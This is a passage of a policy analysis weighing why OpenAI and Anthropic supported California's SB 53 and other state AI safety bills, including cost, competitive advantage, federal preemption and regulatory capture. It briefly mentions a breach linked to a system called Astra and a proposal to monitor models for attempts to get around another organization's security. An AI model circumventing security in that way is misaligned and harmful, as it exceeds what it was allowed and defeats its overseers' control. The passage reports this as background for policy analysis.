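Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI was backing the four additional California bills, which it had not endorsed before, because of AI's "recent jump in capabilities". He did not give this as a reason for the company's position on SB 53.

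The timing supports part of the explanation. OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53 on 21 August, after the Hugging Face breach and its warning about Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get around another organization's security, which closely matches what had just gone wrong. Lehane's tone also changed between July, when he warned states about adding provisions, and September, when he wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

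The breach can't explain the earlier changes. OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April that it was open to a state-led approach, and it proposed mandatory audits on 2 June. Growing AI capabilities may still have influenced those decisions, since OpenAI mentioned in its June plan early signs that AI was speeding up its own development.

#### Low cost once the law was in place

SB 53 had applied to OpenAI since January 2026. Once the company had written a framework and set up the procedures it required, a matching law in another state added little work, and supporting it could improve OpenAI's reputation with almost no downside. This largely explains its praise for matching laws.

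Low cost also helps explain the September endorsements. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that the four bills had already passed the Legislature when OpenAI announced its support, and that Newsom signed two of them that day. One of those two, SB 813, does not require developers to undergo an assessment. Low cost explains less well why OpenAI backed Illinois's audits or asked for more monitoring, because both would give the company new legal duties.

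#### Advantage over rivals

Kimura's warning about a "moat" is plausible because OpenAI had already begun paying for the monitoring it asked California to require of everyone the law covered.

But OpenAI also asked lawmakers to limit frontier rules to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Those rules would mostly burden companies such as Google and Meta, which can easily afford monitoring. OpenAI might gain some time while those companies caught up, but the rules would hardly drive them out of the market. A requirement that later spread to smaller developers would give OpenAI a larger advantage.

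#### A route to federal preemption

OpenAI's June plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), called for a federal law built on SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and for Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks once that law was in place. Supporting the state laws was a sensible way to pursue this, because Congress would find it easier to adopt rules that large states already shared.

This explanation covers the longest period of the four. In March 2025 OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state rules, and by June 2026 it was willing to accept binding duties in return for a single national law.

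The value of the offer depends on what Congress would require. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could release its model if the agency missed its deadline. Khan warns that if Congress preempted state laws before the federal evaluations were ready, SB 53 could disappear with no working replacement. OpenAI said the federal framework should come first, but Congress could easily write preemption into a statute years before an agency was able to test frontier models.

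OpenAI's wish for one national law probably best explains its general direction, while the events of the summer explain why it asked for stricter rules in August and September. Low compliance costs made both easier. The evidence that OpenAI mainly wanted to hurt its competitors is weaker, because it relies on who would benefit from the rules rather than on any known plan.

### Anthropic's support

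Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 deserves the same suspicion. A law close to a company's own practice costs it little and may force competitors to spend more. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He used "regulatory capture" to mean persuading the government to adopt strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow.

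Anthropic said it wanted the rules to bind its competitors too. In its endorsement, it welcomed a "level playing field" with mandatory disclosure, so that competition would not push developers to disclose less. A company would want this protection whether it sincerely wanted to publish its safety work or was looking for an advantage, so the statement is poor evidence of motive.

Amodei replied to Sacks and another critic in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller ones. He noted that many of the rules it favored exempted companies below a certain level of revenue or spending on training. SB 53 is one such law. It most affects Anthropic's largest rivals, several of which have far more money, so it would be an ineffective way to create a monopoly. It could still give Anthropic a modest advantage over a company like xAI, which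 had more work to do to comply.

Kahn adds that rules can favor large companies without ending competition. Restaurant chains probably comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Amodei attributes the concentration of economic power in AI to the computing power that companies need, and that need would remain a barrier without any safety law.

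Anthropic's record on other bills is mixed. Clark criticized the June 2025 version of RAISE, which went further beyond the company's practice than SB 53 did, so Anthropic seemed more comfortable with rules close to what it already did. In 2026, however, it supported Illinois's audits. Khan reports that in June it also proposed a federal testing system that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic would be giving up control over its own releases, so the proposal is hard to explain as an attempt to make only its competitors change. But proposing such a system is much easier than being subject to it, and Congress has not yet imposed one on Anthropic.
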